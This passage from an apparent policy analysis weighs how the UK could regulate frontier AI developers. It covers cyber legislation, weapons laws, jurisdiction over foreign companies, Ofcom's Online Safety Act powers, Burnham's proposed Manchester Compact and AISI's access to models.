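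Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament very little time to examine it. This is a good objection because Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, not amend it. The bill was still not law on November 30, when Burnham promised to pass it.

The clause would be a poor substitute for a frontier law even if Smith is right about its breadth. She explains that the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company uses its model. Coverage would then depend on a developer's customers, so a modest model that helps run the electricity grid could be covered while a far more capable one without such customers was not. Since the bill exists to protect computer systems, ministers probably couldn't use it to require tests of whether a model can help someone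 make biological weapons.

### What the weapons laws cover

Ministers also argue that much of the necessary law already exists. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the AI minister said that liability under existing legislation is the same whether a system uses AI or an older statistical method. This is true for weapons, but it does not address dangerous-capability testing.

The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 does much the same for chemical weapons and also bans their use. Both acts cover some conduct abroad by British people and companies. Making a nerve agent is the same offence whether the person used a chatbot or a library to do it.

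The developer of the chatbot would probably not be guilty of an offense. A model is not a toxin or a weapon, so training one is not an offense under either act. English law punishes people who help with someone else's crime, but the prosecution generally has to prove that they intended to help or believed the crime would happen. As under the US chemical weapons law, this would rarely be true of a developer. If anything, this gives a company a small reason not to test its models, because a worrying result would be evidence of what it knew.

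The Chemical Weapons Act contains a better template for AI rules. People need a license to make or keep the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the government can demand records and admit international inspectors. These rules apply before anyone has done anything wrong. No equivalent rules apply to an AI model that could explain how to make the same chemicals.

### What a UK regulator could reach

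The larger American companies have staff, customers and equipment in Britain, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. The business committee is therefore too pessimistic when it describes most leading developers as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach" on the grounds that their headquarters are in the United States or China.

| In the UK | What a regulator could do | Main limitation |
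| --- | --- | --- |
| Offices and staff | Demand documents, interview employees, fine the local company | The parent company may keep the model and its records abroad |
| Sales to UK users | Make testing a condition of sale | The company can release the model elsewhere first, or leave the UK market |
| Data centers | Inspect the site, check computing records, stop a model from running there | The company can train and run its models in other countries |

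A statute would have to address the first limitation explicitly. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered a notice that the Serious Fraud Office had handed to an executive of KBR, an American engineering company, at a meeting in London. The notice demanded documents that KBR held outside the UK. The court ruled that the office could not require KBR to produce them, even though KBR had British subsidiaries, because Parliament had not clearly extended the office's powers to foreign companies' documents abroad. A frontier AI law that simply let AISI require "any person" to produce training records could fail to cover foreign developers' records abroad for the same reason.

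The second and more fundamental limitation is that a company can delay a model's release in the UK while releasing it everywhere else. In the earlier American example, releasing a model two weeks early was worth $63 million to a company with Anthropic's revenue. If the UK accounts for 4% of that revenue and a British test takes two weeks, the company would lose only about $2.5 million by delaying just the UK launch. It would probably do that, and the test would then not affect what people in other countries could do with the model. A pathogen made abroad with the model's help could still reach Britain.

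A UK law is therefore better suited to getting information than to keeping dangerous models off the world market. If AISI finds that a model gives real help with making a virus, the government can tell the developer and its American counterparts, tighten controls on DNA orders and prepare its health services. The government can do all this without the power to stop a release, but AISI needs access to the model, preferably several weeks before the public gets it.

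### The Online Safety Act as a model

The UK has already tried to regulate technology companies based in the United States. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media, search and pornography sites to protect users from certain kinds of illegal and harmful content. It expressly covers services provided from outside the UK, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it.

Several of Ofcom's powers would transfer well to frontier models. Ofcom can send a company an information notice, and it can be a crime for the company, and in some cases a senior manager, to ignore the notice or lie in reply. Ofcom can also use the notice to make the company run a test and let Ofcom watch the results remotely. It can require a report from an outside expert, whom Ofcom can choose and the company has to pay, an arrangement similar to the one proposed earlier for IVOs. An AISI with the same powers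 could demand a company's compute records, observe a biological test and appoint an auditor.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ten percent would be about $3.3 billion for Anthropic at its revenue pace in the first half of 2026. That is over three times the EU's maximum for general-purpose models. If a company still refuses to comply, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising firms to stop dealing with it, or internet providers to block it.

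Ofcom has had mixed results with foreign companies. It has had the most success with large companies that have a British business to protect. Several big platforms introduced age checks when the children's rules took effect in July 2025. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Elon Musk's X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people. X restricted the feature within days, though other governments were also pressing it to act.

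Smaller companies without a British presence were much harder to bring into compliance. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American forum, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and 4chan refused to pay. The forum had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that the regulator's demands violated its right to free speech. Other sites blocked British visitors instead of complying. American courts generally won't enforce another country's fines, so a company with no assets in the UK can ignore a fine if it is willing to lose its British users.

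The leading AI developers resemble X more than 4chan because they have London offices and sell to British businesses and government departments. A fine based on worldwide revenue should therefore work on them, but it can't make a company pay more than it would lose by leaving the UK. With 4% of its revenue in the UK, the company in the example would earn about $1.3 billion a year there, well below the maximum fine of $3.3 billion. If it expected a fine near the maximum, it might prefer to leave.

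Blocking orders transfer less well to the United Kingdom. According to Narayan's October statement to Parliament, two pilot programs had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 participating departments, and the government was urgently extending the work. If the government blocked a leading developer, it might lose some of its best defensive tools, and the developer would know this. An order that blocked only a new, untested version and left older ones available would be a more credible threat.

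Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first safety duties took effect almost 17 months later, after Ofcom consulted on detailed codes. If a frontier AI bill became law in July 2027 and followed the same timetable, its duties would start around December 2028. A short statute that began with access and information powers could take effect sooner, because those powers need less detailed guidance than safety standards do.

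### The Manchester Compact

Burnham has put most of his effort into an international agreement. In September he said he would use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to broker one, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he gave a committee of senior MPs an outline of what he calls the Manchester Compact.

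*Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In an MP's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham added that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs".

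According to Byrne's transcript, AISI had warned him in a letter the day before his statement that AI might improve too quickly for people to keep it under control, although AISI was highly uncertain about this. Yet his statement announced no compute threshold, required test, penalty or British bill. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, which is the voluntary arrangement the UK already has.

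The G20 has an advantage over any British law because both the United States and China are members. But it works by consensus, and its agreements are not legally binding. The White House would have to agree to any British role, and in September it wanted its own officials to see American models before British officials did. An agreement to use the same tests and exchange the results seems achievable, but each country would still need its own law to make developers take the tests.

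### Legal powers or voluntary access

On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the main argument against a British law, telling the BBC that it could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass", according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but AISI lost access to new models in September with no such law in force.

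Smith cites research by GovAI in which companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames "regulatory friction". The UK has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its figure. The EU has the AI Act as well as stricter rules on digital markets, so the difference of four percentage points is a rough estimate of the effect of the whole package. At that rate, similar regulation in the UK would affect about one more release in 25. The figures combine short delays with models that never arrived, which would affect a hospital or a bank very differently.

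A better argument for caution is that developers who cooperate voluntarily often give testers things no law would require. A developer may show AISI an unfinished model, turn off its safeguards or speak frankly about a problem. If AISI could also fine the company, lawyers would attend every meeting and staff would answer only the questions they were legally required to. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving AISI a right to models and records while another body decided on penalties. The UK separates these roles in aviation, where the Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to collect evidence but does not assign blame, and a separate regulator deals with the airlines.

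American objections are harder for a bill to overcome. If Washington used export controls to forbid a company from giving AISI a model that a British statute required it to provide, the company would have to break one country's law, and it would almost certainly obey its own country's. The September episode seems to have been different, since reports described a White House request. Under such a statute, a company that had received only a request could have answered that British law required it to provide the model. That answer might have annoyed the White House, which could retaliate against Britain in trade or intelligence matters. To lower this risk, a bill could let AISI test at the same time as CAISI and accept CAISI's results where their tests overlapped.

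A narrow law would probably affect investment less than ministers fear. Labour's original promise concerned a "handful" of companies, and a spending threshold like those in the American bills would exempt British startups. Two years of uncertainty about what the law will require also harms business, as the speaker in the January debate pointed out.

Size reporting would be the easiest duty to start with. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU already has to record its parameter count and training compute for the European Commission's AI Office. A British law could require the same developer to send AISI a confidential copy. This would cost very little and would not depend on American permission to test models. AISI could use the figures to decide which models to ask for first.
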